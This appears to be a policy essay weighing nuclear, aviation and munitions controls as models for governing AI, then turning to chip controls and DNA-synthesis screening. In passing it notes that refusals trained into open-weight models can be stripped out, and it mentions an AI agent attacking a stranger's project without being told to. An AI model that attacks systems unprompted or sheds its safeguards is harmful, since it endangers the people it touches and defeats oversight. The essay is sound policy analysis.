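*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares AI development with uranium enrichment in detail. To make nuclear fuel or a bomb, a country mines uranium ore, turns it into a powder called yellowcake, and enriches it to a low or high level. In AI, manufacturers turn raw materials into chips, which a developer uses to train a model to a lower or higher level of capability. Both processes need an input that is difficult and expensive to produce and that outsiders can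 measure. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the parallel isn't exact. A chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, because the material that goes through it is data.

Chips may be easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect. Each dual-use item on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. A government that can influence that company can restrict every producer that relies on it. Governments have much less control over the other ingredients of AI. Sastry and colleagues point out that people can easily share data, algorithms and trained models, and that one person's use of them doesn't reduce what is available to others.

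They also list several weaknesses in the comparison:

- An inspector who finds highly enriched uranium can guess at a fairly short list of purposes, but a powerful model has a great many uses.
- Chips are not radioactive, so border officials cannot detect them as they detect nuclear material.
- Nothing in the nuclear case corresponds to publishing model weights. Knowing a bomb's design does not save anyone the trouble of getting uranium, but someone who downloads a trained model can skip the most expensive part of the work.
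- Governments built the nuclear rules over decades, largely in response to crises, and the result is still a patchwork.

Publication of weights is the most serious of these problems. Controls on chips can slow the training of a dangerous model, but once somebody publishes its weights, others need only enough computing power to run it, which is far less than training requires. The computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability also keeps falling as algorithms and chips improve, whereas physics sets a minimum for the uranium in a bomb of a given design. Sastry and colleagues conclude that such controls may do more to delay a capability than to prevent it, and that society has to use the extra time to prepare.

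### What an aircraft buyer is free to do

The critic's claim that anyone with the money can buy a dangerous plane is broadly true. The actor John Travolta, for example, kept a Boeing 707 at his house in Florida. But both the plane and its pilot need official approval before the owner can legally fly it. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new design before a manufacturer can sell ordinary passenger planes built to it. The FAA also certifies each aircraft as fit to fly and registers the owner. A private pilot usually needs at least 40 hours of flying, a written exam and a flight test, and commanding a jet requires a further qualification for that type.

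Most of these rules exist to prevent accidents. An engineer who certifies a wing checks that it is structurally sound and doesn't vet the plane's buyer. The September 11 hijackers boarded airliners as passengers, and the ones who took the controls had trained as pilots, most of them at American flight schools. Two months after the attacks, Congress required background checks on foreigners who wanted to learn to fly larger aircraft, and it later extended the checks to smaller ones. American citizens only have to prove their citizenship. Airlines also had to fit reinforced cockpit doors, which protect against hijackers regardless of their nationality or training.

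These rules still leave a gap, as the critic says. In 2010 an American software engineer with a pilot's licence flew his own small plane into a tax office in Austin, Texas, killing himself and one other person. Checks on foreign students would not have stopped him. Governments tolerate this gap partly because a light aircraft does less damage than an airliner, and they guard airliners much more closely.

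Approving an aircraft's design is similar to testing a model before release, and most AI tests are better suited to finding faults in the model than to identifying who will misuse it. A pilot's licence is closer to the user licensing that Smith mentions. It helps guard against terrorism partly because a student spends weeks training with an instructor who may notice something odd. In August 2001, staff at a flight school in Minnesota reported a student named Zacarias Moussaoui, who later pleaded guilty to conspiring with the September 11 hijackers. Using an AI agent requires no lessons. The developer of a hosted model can watch for suspicious requests instead, but nobody can do this when a person runs an open-weight model at home.

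### The plans for an F-16

The United States controls the drawings of military aircraft as well as the planes. The F-16 fighter is on the Munitions List, so its detailed design and production data are controlled too. An American engineer who emailed the plans to a foreign government without permission would commit a crime, even though the recipient would still need an aircraft industry to build the plane. Private buyers can own the aircraft itself with official permission. In 2021 a company called Top Aces brought former Israeli F-16s to Arizona to play the enemy in US Air Force training.

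Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, raised the F-16 in a debate with Guillaume Verdon, the Extropic co-founder who wants advanced AI kept out of any one government's or company's control. After getting Verdon to accept that some technologies might deserve a ban, Leahy asked whether anyone should be free to publish the blueprints for an F-16. He pressed for an answer, then asked whether developers should publish an AI that could design one. They didn't get far with the point before the debate moved on.

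US law forbids publishing plans like these without a license, which answers Leahy's opening question. The follow-up is harder because an AI that could design a fighter could also design airliners, wind turbines and much else. That makes it more like an aerospace engineer than a blueprint. The United States lets people become engineers even though they might design fighters, but it restricts what they may tell foreigners about the fighters they have worked on. Under that precedent, officials would restrict certain answers from the AI but not the model itself.

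That policy would be reasonable if models were as scarce as engineers. But a country that lures away an engineer gets only one person, who may not want to cooperate, while a country that downloads a model can run as many copies as it has chips for and remove any refusals the developer trained into it. Leahy's example also has a weakness. Building an F-16 takes factories, special alloys and thousands of skilled workers, so even a free and perfect designer would not enable an individual to build one. The argument for withholding a model is stronger when most of the work is design, as with attack software.

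### Patel's case for banning uses

Patel rejects the nuclear comparison in his own essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast, although he put it to Huang as devil's advocate. He argues that a nuclear bomb does one thing, while AI resembles industrialisation, which transformed every part of the economy. In his view, Ben Thompson's reasoning about Anthropic, applied to the Industrial Revolution, would have let the government seize any factory and destroy any business that refused its orders, because industrialisation changed the balance of military power. Industry also made possible aerial bombing, chemical weapons and eventually the atomic bomb. Patel writes that free societies banned or regulated those particular uses and left the rest of industry in private hands. He wants the same for AI, with laws against specific destructive acts that would also be wrong if a person did them, such as cyberattacks,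 and against government abuses such as mass surveillance.

Patel's main reason is distrust of government. Anthropic has suggested that the most advanced AI may eventually need rules closer to those for nuclear energy or finance. Patel fears that officials could stretch the vague terms in such rules, such as "catastrophic risk" or "autonomy risk". An administration could call a model deceptive because it criticised tariffs, or an autonomy risk because it refused to help with surveillance. The government had already used two laws unrelated to AI against Anthropic. The chip controls give his fear some support. Although they used an exact technical score, officials kept enough discretion to refuse Nvidia's sales, allow them again and take a quarter of the revenue.

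Patel's argument also depends on several developers competing. He says that if only one company could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, it should not be private. He admits that having no regulation is unrealistic and that rules could help companies that fear being undercut if they spend more on safety. He also admits that he doesn't know how to design a system that governments would not abuse.

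Industrial history supports Patel less than he suggests, because governments often regulated technologies before anyone misused them. After a series of deadly boiler explosions, Congress passed an 1852 law requiring inspectors to test steamboat boilers and license the engineers who ran them. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them, and it lets inspectors into ordinary chemical plants. Patel speaks of "bans and regulations", so he might accept measures like these. If he does, his argument is about how narrow the rules should be, and it gives no reason to wait until somebody misuses the technology.

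Waiting until after a harm to punish it works well in many cases, because people who weigh the consequences will hold back if the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity exceeds the gain. Suppose a fraudster hopes to make $10,000 and has a one in five chance of a penalty as bad as losing $100,000. The expected loss is $20,000, twice the gain. If the fraudster lives in a country that will not extradite them, and the chance of punishment falls to one in 200, the expected loss is only $500. The penalty would have to be more than 20 times as harsh to deter the same person. No penalty can deter someone who expects to die in the attack, or an AI agent that attacks a stranger's project without anyone having told it to.

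Even a well-targeted penalty comes after the harm. A bank can refund a stolen payment, and a power company can restore power by closing its circuit breakers, but nobody can recall a virus that has begun to spread. Punishing someone after a pandemic that killed millions would achieve little, except perhaps to deter the next person.

Patel could answer that criminal law can apply before an attack. Developing or possessing a biological weapon is already a crime in the United States, so the police can arrest someone who is still working on one. This is the best defence of regulation by use, but it holds only if somebody finds out in time. A developer that hosts its own model may see the requests and report them, as flight instructors did with Moussaoui. Wide access to open-weight models, which Patel expects to be nearly as good within about a year, would remove that warning.

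For fraud, harassment and most hacking, punishing use is probably enough, and it spares everyone else from having to ask permission. The case for acting earlier depends on harms that are both very large and irreversible. Sastry and colleagues similarly recommend using controls on chips only against risks that justify action in advance, and exempting small-scale computing.

### What separates the cases

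Three practical differences explain more of this variety than whether a product counts as a weapon: how easily people can copy it, how many suppliers there are, and how much harm one user can do. Weapon status explains little. For example, governments do not call the H100 chip a weapon, yet they track it more closely than many guns.

| | Ease of copying | Suppliers | Harm one user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
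| Phone processor | Needs a chip factory | Several | Little |
| Leading AI chip | Needs one of the most advanced factories | Very few | Little with one chip, more with thousands |
| Light aircraft | Needs a workshop and skilled labour | Many | Usually a few deaths |
| Airliner | Needs a large industry | Two dominate | Thousands of deaths |
| Model on its developer's computers | Easy for anyone who steals the weights | A few leading developers | Depends on its abilities and safeguards |
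| Open-weight model | Almost free | Anyone with a copy | Depends on its abilities, as safeguards can be removed |

People are allowed to own phone chips and light aircraft because one owner can do only limited damage with them. Airliners can do far more damage, but they are hard to obtain, hard to fly and impossible to hide, so governments can concentrate on airports, crews and cockpit doors. A single leading AI chip does no damage, but only a few companies can make these chips, so governments have an unusually good opportunity to control them. This is a large part of why governments regulate chips even though their real concern is the models.

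A model whose developer keeps the weights private is a little like a chartered plane. The customer chooses the destination, but the company flies the plane and can refuse the trip. Aviation rules offer some guidance for regulating such models, including testing before release, customer checks for the riskiest services and a duty to report incidents. Because there are only a few leading developers, a government could enforce such rules without dealing with every user.

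An open-weight model can be copied as easily as a song, whereas each plane or chip has to be built separately, so comparisons with Huang's factories and Travolta's hangar don't help. The best open-weight models are approaching the abilities of systems that companies now keep under guard. Once a model is published, the supply of chips still limits how many copies a person can run at once, which matters for an army of a million AI hackers but much less for a single attack. An open-weight model that could do what GPT-6.2 Astra did to AISI's hardened test network would need far fewer than 750 H100s.

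## What nuclear controls restrict: knowledge and material

The critic who commented on Smith's essay wrote that anyone who wants to know how to make a nuclear bomb can find out without an AI, and that governments regulate the making of weapons but not information. The first claim is partly true, but the second is wrong, at least in the United States, where passing on nuclear weapon data can lead to life in prison. Still, governments rely much more on controlling plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which, unlike information, can't be downloaded. This supports the critic's broader view that controls should target physical production.

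### Information that is secret from birth

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress created a category of information called Restricted Data, which it kept when it rewrote the Act in 1954. The definition covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Most government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but anything that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists until the government declassifies it. Lawyers call it "born secret" or "born classified".

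The definition does not mention who produced the information. The US government has argued that it covers the work of private citizens who have never seen a secret document. On that reading, it would also cover a bomb design written by a chatbot.

Congress nearly chose a narrower rule, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). Senator Brien McMahon's first draft, from December 1945, encouraged scientists to share basic science and restricted only technical processes. After news broke of Soviet spies in the American and Canadian atomic projects, McMahon's committee dropped the distinction and changed the title of the relevant section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". Even so, a Senate report on the bill said that other nations "can and will discover" the same facts, and that secrecy gave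 only temporary protection.

An earlier attempt at secrecy had backfired. In 1940, American physicists agreed to stop publishing work that might help Germany build a bomb. Two years later, a young Soviet physicist, G. N. Flyorov, noticed that the leading physicists in the field no longer appeared in the journals. He concluded that the Americans had made their research secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge him to start work on a bomb.

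Anyone who passes on Restricted Data intending to harm the United States or help a foreign country can go to prison for life. If they only had reason to believe that the data would be used in this way, the maximum sentence is ten years. But the Act does not forbid possessing the data or require private researchers to submit their work for approval. In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the system, repeatedly drafted rules for privately produced data but never issued them, because of doubts about whether Congress had authorised them and whether the Constitution allowed them.

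A separate regulation, Part 810, requires Americans to get permission from the Department of Energy before they assist a foreign nuclear programme in ways that could contribute to producing special nuclear material, even if they only give advice or training and none of it is secret. The department has given general permission for much civilian work with friendly countries, but work with China, for example, needs specific approval. Information that is already public is exempt. In 2017 an American engineer, Szuhsiung Ho, received a two-year prison sentence for recruiting American experts, without permission, to give a Chinese state-owned power company technical help with civilian reactors. Nobody accused him of supplying uranium or a bomb design.

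### The Progressive's article on the hydrogen bomb

The best-known test of born secrecy came in 1979, over an article in The Progressive, a small political magazine. The magazine had asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer, to write about secrecy in the nuclear weapons industry. Morland had taken only a few undergraduate science courses and had no access to secret documents. Over about six months, he worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates by reading public sources, visiting weapons plants with official permission and interviewing employees. His article was titled "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". He and his editors believed that citizens needed such information to hold informed opinions about nuclear weapons.

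In February the magazine sent the draft to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that parts of the article were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The editors refused, and the government sued.

On 26 March, Judge Robert Warren offered the two sides mediation by a panel that would include weapons scientists and journalists. When they did not both accept, he barred the magazine from publishing the disputed parts. In his opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since making a hydrogen bomb takes a large, sophisticated industry and a group of resourceful scientists, and nobody builds one "in the basement". But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country build one sooner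 by steering it away from dead ends. As an example, he mentioned French physicists in the late 1930s who overlooked a seemingly elementary part of the idea of a chain reaction, which no other nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

Warren also gave weight to Morland's skill in recognising which published facts mattered and putting them together. This part of his reasoning applies fairly well to AI, since a language model can collect and sort scattered facts with little effort from its user. The Federation of American Scientists, which had urged a settlement, foresaw that other technologies, such as genetic engineering, might raise the same conflict.

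The defence's argument soon grew stronger when a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found two reports on weapons design on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the first atomic bombs. Officials had declassified the reports by mistake, and the public had been able to read them for several years. One contained all three concepts that the government called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb. In June the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin nevertheless refused, in a second ruling, to lift the injunction. Warren held that an official error had not legally put the reports in the public domain, although he could not tell whether any foreign agent had read them.

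Charles Hansen, a Californian computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, sent members of Congress and several newspapers a letter that disclosed much the same information as Morland's article. On 15 September the government obtained an order to stop a student newspaper in Berkeley from printing the letter. The next day another newspaper, The Madison Press Connection, published it. On 17 September the government dropped its cases against the student newspaper and The Progressive, which ran Morland's article in November.

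By suing, the government had also confirmed part of what it wanted to hide. It filed public statements by Defence Secretary Harold Brown and a weapons consultant, which showed that Morland had the basic principles right. Until then, a foreign reader would have had to guess which of several published theories was correct. When four scientists at Argonne, a government laboratory, complained about this to a senator, the Department of Energy classified their letter. The letter remained classified even after national publications had printed it in full.

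No appeals court ruled on the injunction, and in 1980 the Justice Department announced it would not prosecute anyone. Two questions about the Act therefore remain open: whether Restricted Data includes things that private people work out for themselves, and whether Congress meant a ban on "communicating" such data to cover publishing it. The department told Congress that the law had been effective, since two judges had enforced it. Representative Paul McCloskey pointed out that the law had not suppressed the information. He suggested that officials now depended more on the threat of the law than on the law itself, and a department lawyer conceded that this "may very well be true".

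### What three physicists could design

The US government had already tested whether beginners could design a nuclear bomb from public information. From May 1964 to April 1967, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California paid three physicists to try, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). D. A. Dobson, D. N. Pipkorn and R. W. Selden had recently finished their doctorates and had little or no experience of nuclear physics. They had basic computing and technical support, but could read only unclassified sources. The laboratory wanted to know whether the next country to seek a bomb, the "Nth country", could design one that would give a small nation real influence abroad.

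They produced a design that the laboratory judged credible, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents. The archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's...* (2003) recounts that the three later learned their device, if built and working, would have been as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The government has released the laboratory's 1967 summary only with heavy deletions, even in the list of unclassified publications that the three had read. Presumably officials thought the next beginner could use such a list to find the right sources.

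The experiment covered only design. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Weekly Document 8* (2012), thinks a paper design is trivial compared with producing the fissile material, making the parts and assembling them without getting killed. Nobody built or tested the device, so the claim that it would have worked depends on the laboratory experts' judgement. The designers were also far from typical members of the public.

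Still, the result suggests that a chatbot able to explain bomb design would add less danger than one might expect. Three capable physicists did that work sixty years ago with a library and the computers of the time, and almost any government can find people like them. The chatbot would make more difference to a small group that had obtained fissile material but had no physicist.

### The argument from tacit knowledge

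In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that documents alone are not enough to make a nuclear weapon. They drew on interviews with designers at the American weapons laboratories. The designers said their computer programs never fully captured what happens in an explosion, so they relied on judgement that took years to learn from experienced colleagues.

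MacKenzie and Spinardi also compared the histories of several countries' programmes. Spies had given the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war. If written information were enough, the Soviet Union and Britain should both have built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did, but they took longer. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if governments stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons for long enough, the people with the necessary skill would die and the world would partly forget how to make the weapons.

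Skill and material are hard to separate in this comparison. The Soviet Union was very short of uranium after the war, and however good their design was, its scientists could not test a bomb until a reactor had produced enough plutonium. The Nth Country Experiment also suggests that a crude bomb takes less tacit knowledge to design than a modern warhead, which has to be small, safe and reliable. Much of the remaining skill is in making the parts, and a chatbot's advice would help less with that.

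### Why fissile material is the chokepoint

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, in which a chain reaction can release enough energy for an explosion. In practice this is highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the type a bomb needs, so a country has to concentrate that type, usually with thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a country has to separate it from intensely radioactive used fuel. Both routes take large plants, specialised equipment and usually years of work. The United States spent more than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's budget on the plants that made the material, and about 4 per cent on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb.

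In the 1960s, US defence secretary Robert McNamara thought eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He expected many others to follow as the cost fell, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. The House Committee on Government Operations observed that the treaty in effect treated the knowledge as already public and tried to control the materials instead.

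Nine countries have nuclear weapons, including only three of McNamara's eight. South Africa built a few bombs and then dismantled them. The treaty only partly explains why the weapons haven't spread further, because some countries, such as Germany and Japan, had American protection and so less need for a bomb. But both countries have had plenty of physicists and access to the same published research as everyone else, so public knowledge was clearly not enough to make the weapons spread.

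### Counting the material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects civilian sites such as power plants and research reactors. It checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not moving material from these sites into military use (Chatham House, *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, 2023).

An inspection is much like a financial audit. Each plant reports how much nuclear material it holds, receives and sends out, and inspectors compare the records with their own measurements. They also seal containers and install cameras, so that they don't have to measure everything again on each visit. For any period, they can calculate:

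unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is rarely zero, because every measurement has some error. The IAEA therefore has to decide how big a loss its inspectors must be able to detect, and how soon. It uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within about a month if the material is close to usable in a weapon, within three months if it is still in used fuel, and within a year if it would need further enrichment.

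Significant quantities are planning figures for inspectors, and some physicists argue that they are too high because a skilled team could build a weapon with less material. They are also hard to apply at the largest plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are uncertain by 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Cameras, seals and frequent checks partly compensate for this uncertainty.

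Inspectors can also miss a site that nobody has told them about. After the Gulf War of 1991, they found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while its declared material passed inspection. The IAEA responded with a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places. But the agency can only report a violation and leave other governments to act. North Korea expelled its inspectors, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006.

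### Restricting the equipment

Governments also try to keep equipment for making fissile material away from the wrong buyers. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device that used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal body, according to the European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety*. Its members agree on two lists of goods and enforce them through their own export laws. One list covers items made for nuclear use, such as reactors and centrifuge parts, which members should generally sell only to countries that accept IAEA inspections. The other covers dual-use goods such as precision machine tools.

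These controls also cover knowledge, and the case of Abdul Qadeer Khan shows why. In the 1970s Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch company, took centrifuge designs and supplier details back to Pakistan. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The stolen designs probably saved these countries years of work, but the countries still needed thousands of precisely made parts. In 2003 American and allied governments intercepted a ship carrying such parts to Libya, which helped expose the network.

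States control both knowledge and material, but controls on material do more to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Fissile material is scarce and slow to make, and even a country that knows exactly what to do has to build plants to make it. Those plants are hard to hide for long, so other governments usually have time to react. Keeping knowledge secret mainly gives them more time.

### Which of these features AI shares

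Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to enriched uranium in AI, much closer than finished models, partly because a seller can withhold chips from a buyer.

| | Weapons-grade material | Data-centre chips | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | Yes | Yes, for now | Only while the developer keeps the weights private |
| Detectable | Large plants are, and the material is radioactive | Large data centres are, but single chips are easy to smuggle | Hardly at all |
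| Slow to make | Years for a new producer | Years for a new producer | Months to train, minutes to copy |
| Used up or tied down | Every bomb needs more | Every buyer needs more | One file serves any number of users |

The last row matters most for a non-proliferation regime because a single stolen file could undo the regime. Sastry and colleagues warn that narrow models trained with little computing power could have dangerous abilities. Specialised biological design tools could be an example, and counting chips would not detect them.

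### Proposals to copy the nuclear regime

Several leaders of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, have suggested an international agency modelled on the IAEA. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives one of the more detailed plans. Each country would first regulate its own largest training runs. An International AI Agency would then set common safeguards, check that countries were applying them, and promote research and the sharing of benefits. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, countries that did not meet the agency's standards could not import the best chips. This resembles the bargain in the NPT, except that the reward for accepting inspection would be access to chips instead of peaceful nuclear technology.

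To make this enforceable, Belfield suggests random audits and a registry that gives every advanced chip its own identity number. Auditors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditors would learn nothing about the content of its work.

Belfield's plan assumes that the most capable models will keep needing vastly more computing power. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and Belfield thought another 10,000-fold increase possible by 2030. A training run of that size would need tens of millions of chips like the H100, and as much electricity as a city of a million people. Such a project would be about as hard to hide as an enrichment plant, and only a few organisations could afford it. Belfield acknowledges that the case for his institutions would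 be much weaker if better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computing power, or if developers could spread training across many sites.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, focuses more on terrorists and rivalry between states. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to track advanced chips, protect the weights of the most capable models from theft, and require safeguards against misuse. They argue that even rival powers share an interest in keeping such systems, like fissile material, from terrorists. They also expect states to deter one another from racing for dominance, by threatening to sabotage any project that comes too close. Their plan combines physical and information control, much as nuclear policy does.

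### Objections to the nuclear model

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study defence technology, describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something others cannot get elsewhere, and Horowitz and Kahn think AI has no such ingredient. Chips come closest, but smugglers have already moved large numbers of them to China, and Chinese companies may eventually make their own. If open-weight models are good enough for most commercial, criminal and military purposes, countries will also have less reason to want restricted chips, and fewer governments will accept inspections in exchange for access to them.

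Horowitz and Kahn say that AI is "not a weapon at all". They argue that it is useful in nearly every industry, whereas nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy. They grant that AI may help a country acquire weapons of mass destruction, but argue that having more people with doctorates in physics would too, and governments do not regulate degrees like weapons. The Nth Country Experiment supports this argument for bomb design, but the argument is weaker where expertise is scarcer or where there is no barrier comparable to obtaining fissile material, as with attacks on computers.

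Their last objection is that even a crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's strategic position, while AI becomes more useful gradually, like electricity or engines. They allow that a breakthrough to superintelligence could be an exception, and this is the possibility Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are writing about. For particular tasks, the change can already be abrupt, as it was on AISI's hardened test network.

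Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that both technologies need finite physical inputs, but think the differences matter more. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, so inspectors can watch for those steps, whereas the same AI system can help a chemist design a medicine or a terrorist make a nerve agent. The division between civilian and military use is less sharp than they suggest, since France separates plutonium for civilian fuel. Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, which is largely what the dispute over Iran's programme has been about. Even so, inspectors can measure enrichment, and AI has nothing equivalent to measure.

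The critics' alternatives also have weaknesses. Klyman and Piliero would mostly restrict behaviour, as the United States and China did in 2015 when they promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking. American officials later accused China of breaking that promise, and promises between governments don't stop a private person like Smith's teenager, Eric. Klyman and Piliero also want companies to assess risks before release, which would help more in his case. Horowitz and Kahn prefer to adapt existing bodies, and mention the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the International Civil Aviation Organization. But the FDA keeps a new drug off the market until its maker has shown it is safe and effective, so copying that approach could restrict AI developers more than many non-proliferation plans would.

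The two sides are partly talking about different models. Belfield's agency could supervise the few companies that train the largest models, as long as training them requires huge numbers of scarce chips. The critics are right that it could not contain those models' abilities for long, because smaller developers reach them later with less computing power, and some publish the weights. Nuclear inspectors have had decades to keep bombs from spreading, but open-weight models have recently been only months behind the best closed ones at attacking computers. Once a model that can help design a virus is free to download, a government has to restrict the DNA and laboratory work that the user still needs, much as nuclear controls restrict plutonium.

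## Controlling physical production: gene synthesis and laboratories

Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on a few large plants. Biological production is harder to inspect, because germs copy themselves and an ordinary laboratory can grow many of them. The closest thing to a chokepoint is the industry that makes DNA to order. In early 2024 Dean Ball argued that governments worried about AI and biological weapons should guard chokepoints like this one and mostly leave AI models alone. The United States tightened its rules on made-to-order DNA in November 2026, but they bind only people and institutions that take federal research money, so they don't cover Smith's teenager, Eric, who takes none.

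### Ball's case for guarding the equipment

Ball made the argument in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He was answering Amodei, who had told the US Senate that within two or three years AI could greatly increase the number of people able to carry out a large biological attack. Amodei wanted the government to regulate models somewhat as it regulates cars or aircraft.

Ball argues that software is a form of knowledge and spreads like it, so governments struggle to contain it. He expects a rule that covers only the leading developers to stop working before long, because others soon catch up. For example, the French company Mistral had just released an open-weight model that matched OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at about a quarter of the size. Useful biology models can also be cheap. CodonBERT, which designs mRNA of the kind used in some Covid vaccines, was trained on only four graphics chips, and Ball estimated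 that renting that much computing power would cost about $1,000.

Rules about models also won't deter someone planning a massacre, who does not worry about a fine from the Commerce Department. To keep dangerous models from that person, a government would have to remove open-weight models, the software for building them and much scientific data from the internet for everybody. Ball thinks this would take something like China's Great Firewall.

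Besides instructions, making a biological weapon takes practical skill, machines for synthesising DNA or RNA, and in almost all cases a substantial laboratory. Ball points to AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It was a breakthrough, but biologists still have to do experiments to learn how a protein behaves inside a cell.

Finally, Ball argues that a government can regulate specialised equipment, even strictly, at little cost to free thought, speech and research. He therefore wants it to tackle the danger at "almost every part of the production chain other than AI". He proposed:

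- export controls on equipment for synthesising DNA and RNA
- mandatory screening of DNA and RNA orders
- identity checks on the customers of data centres and of cloud laboratories, where robots run experiments for people elsewhere
- diplomacy to persuade as many other countries as possible to do the same.

Ball's point that attackers would ignore the rules is a strong argument against trying to withdraw open-weight models, but a weak one against safeguards on models that people can reach only through their developer. Attackers would ignore rules on DNA too, but screening works because it binds the company that sells the DNA. A rule that makes an AI developer refuse certain requests works in the same way, as long as the developer keeps the weights private. Ball's own list also includes data centres, which are part of the production chain for AI.

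In 2025 Ball had a chance to turn some of this into policy when he worked in the White House and helped draft the AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published that July. The plan called for every institution with federal research funding to use only DNA suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and for this to be enforced rather than left to voluntary promises. It also called for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers and for the government to test leading AI models for national security risks.

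In June 2026 Ball signed an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, as did Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis. The signatories call the evidence about present dangers "genuinely mixed", but see a real possibility that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons will erode. Ball still supports the same remedy, but he has now endorsed a more worried account of the models than he gave in 2024, when he doubted that chatbots added much to what was already on the internet.

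### How a supplier screens an order

A gene synthesis company makes DNA from a text file. The customer sends a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA, and receives the molecule by post. Drug companies and universities order DNA this way all the time, because it saves them weeks of work. Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA company Ansa Biotechnologies, outlines the checks in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. In full, screening has five steps:

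1. The customer places an order, giving the sequence, a name, an institution and a delivery address.
2. Software compares the sequence with databases of genes from dangerous pathogens and toxins.
3. If it finds a worrying match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use.
4. The company fills, delays or refuses the order.
5. It reports an order that it cannot explain to the authorities, and keeps a record.

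The simplest way to compare two sequences is to count the positions at which they agree:

identity = matching positions ÷ positions compared

Two ten-letter sequences that differ in one place are 90 per cent identical. Real programs also allow for missing letters and compare the proteins that the DNA would produce. Rules on screening set a minimum length because short sequences often match by chance. There are about a million possible ten-letter sequences, so any one turns up thousands of times by chance in the three billion letters of the human genome. There are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of 50 letters, so an exact match of that length is almost never a coincidence.

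An order that matches a dangerous organism's genes may still be innocent, because harmless organisms share some of those genes and vaccine researchers need to study dangerous organisms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a supplier receives 100,000 orders, one of them from an attacker. Its software flags 97 per cent of dangerous orders and 1 per cent of harmless ones, so it will flag about 1,000 harmless orders and, most likely, the attacker's. The staff then have to identify the attacker among the flagged customers, so the quality of the customer check matters as much as that of the software.

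### From voluntary guidance to a condition on grants

Screening of DNA orders began as a voluntary practice. In 2006, a buyer obtained a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not adequately vetted the order, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). Leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2009 and agreed on common checks, and the US government published voluntary guidance in 2010.

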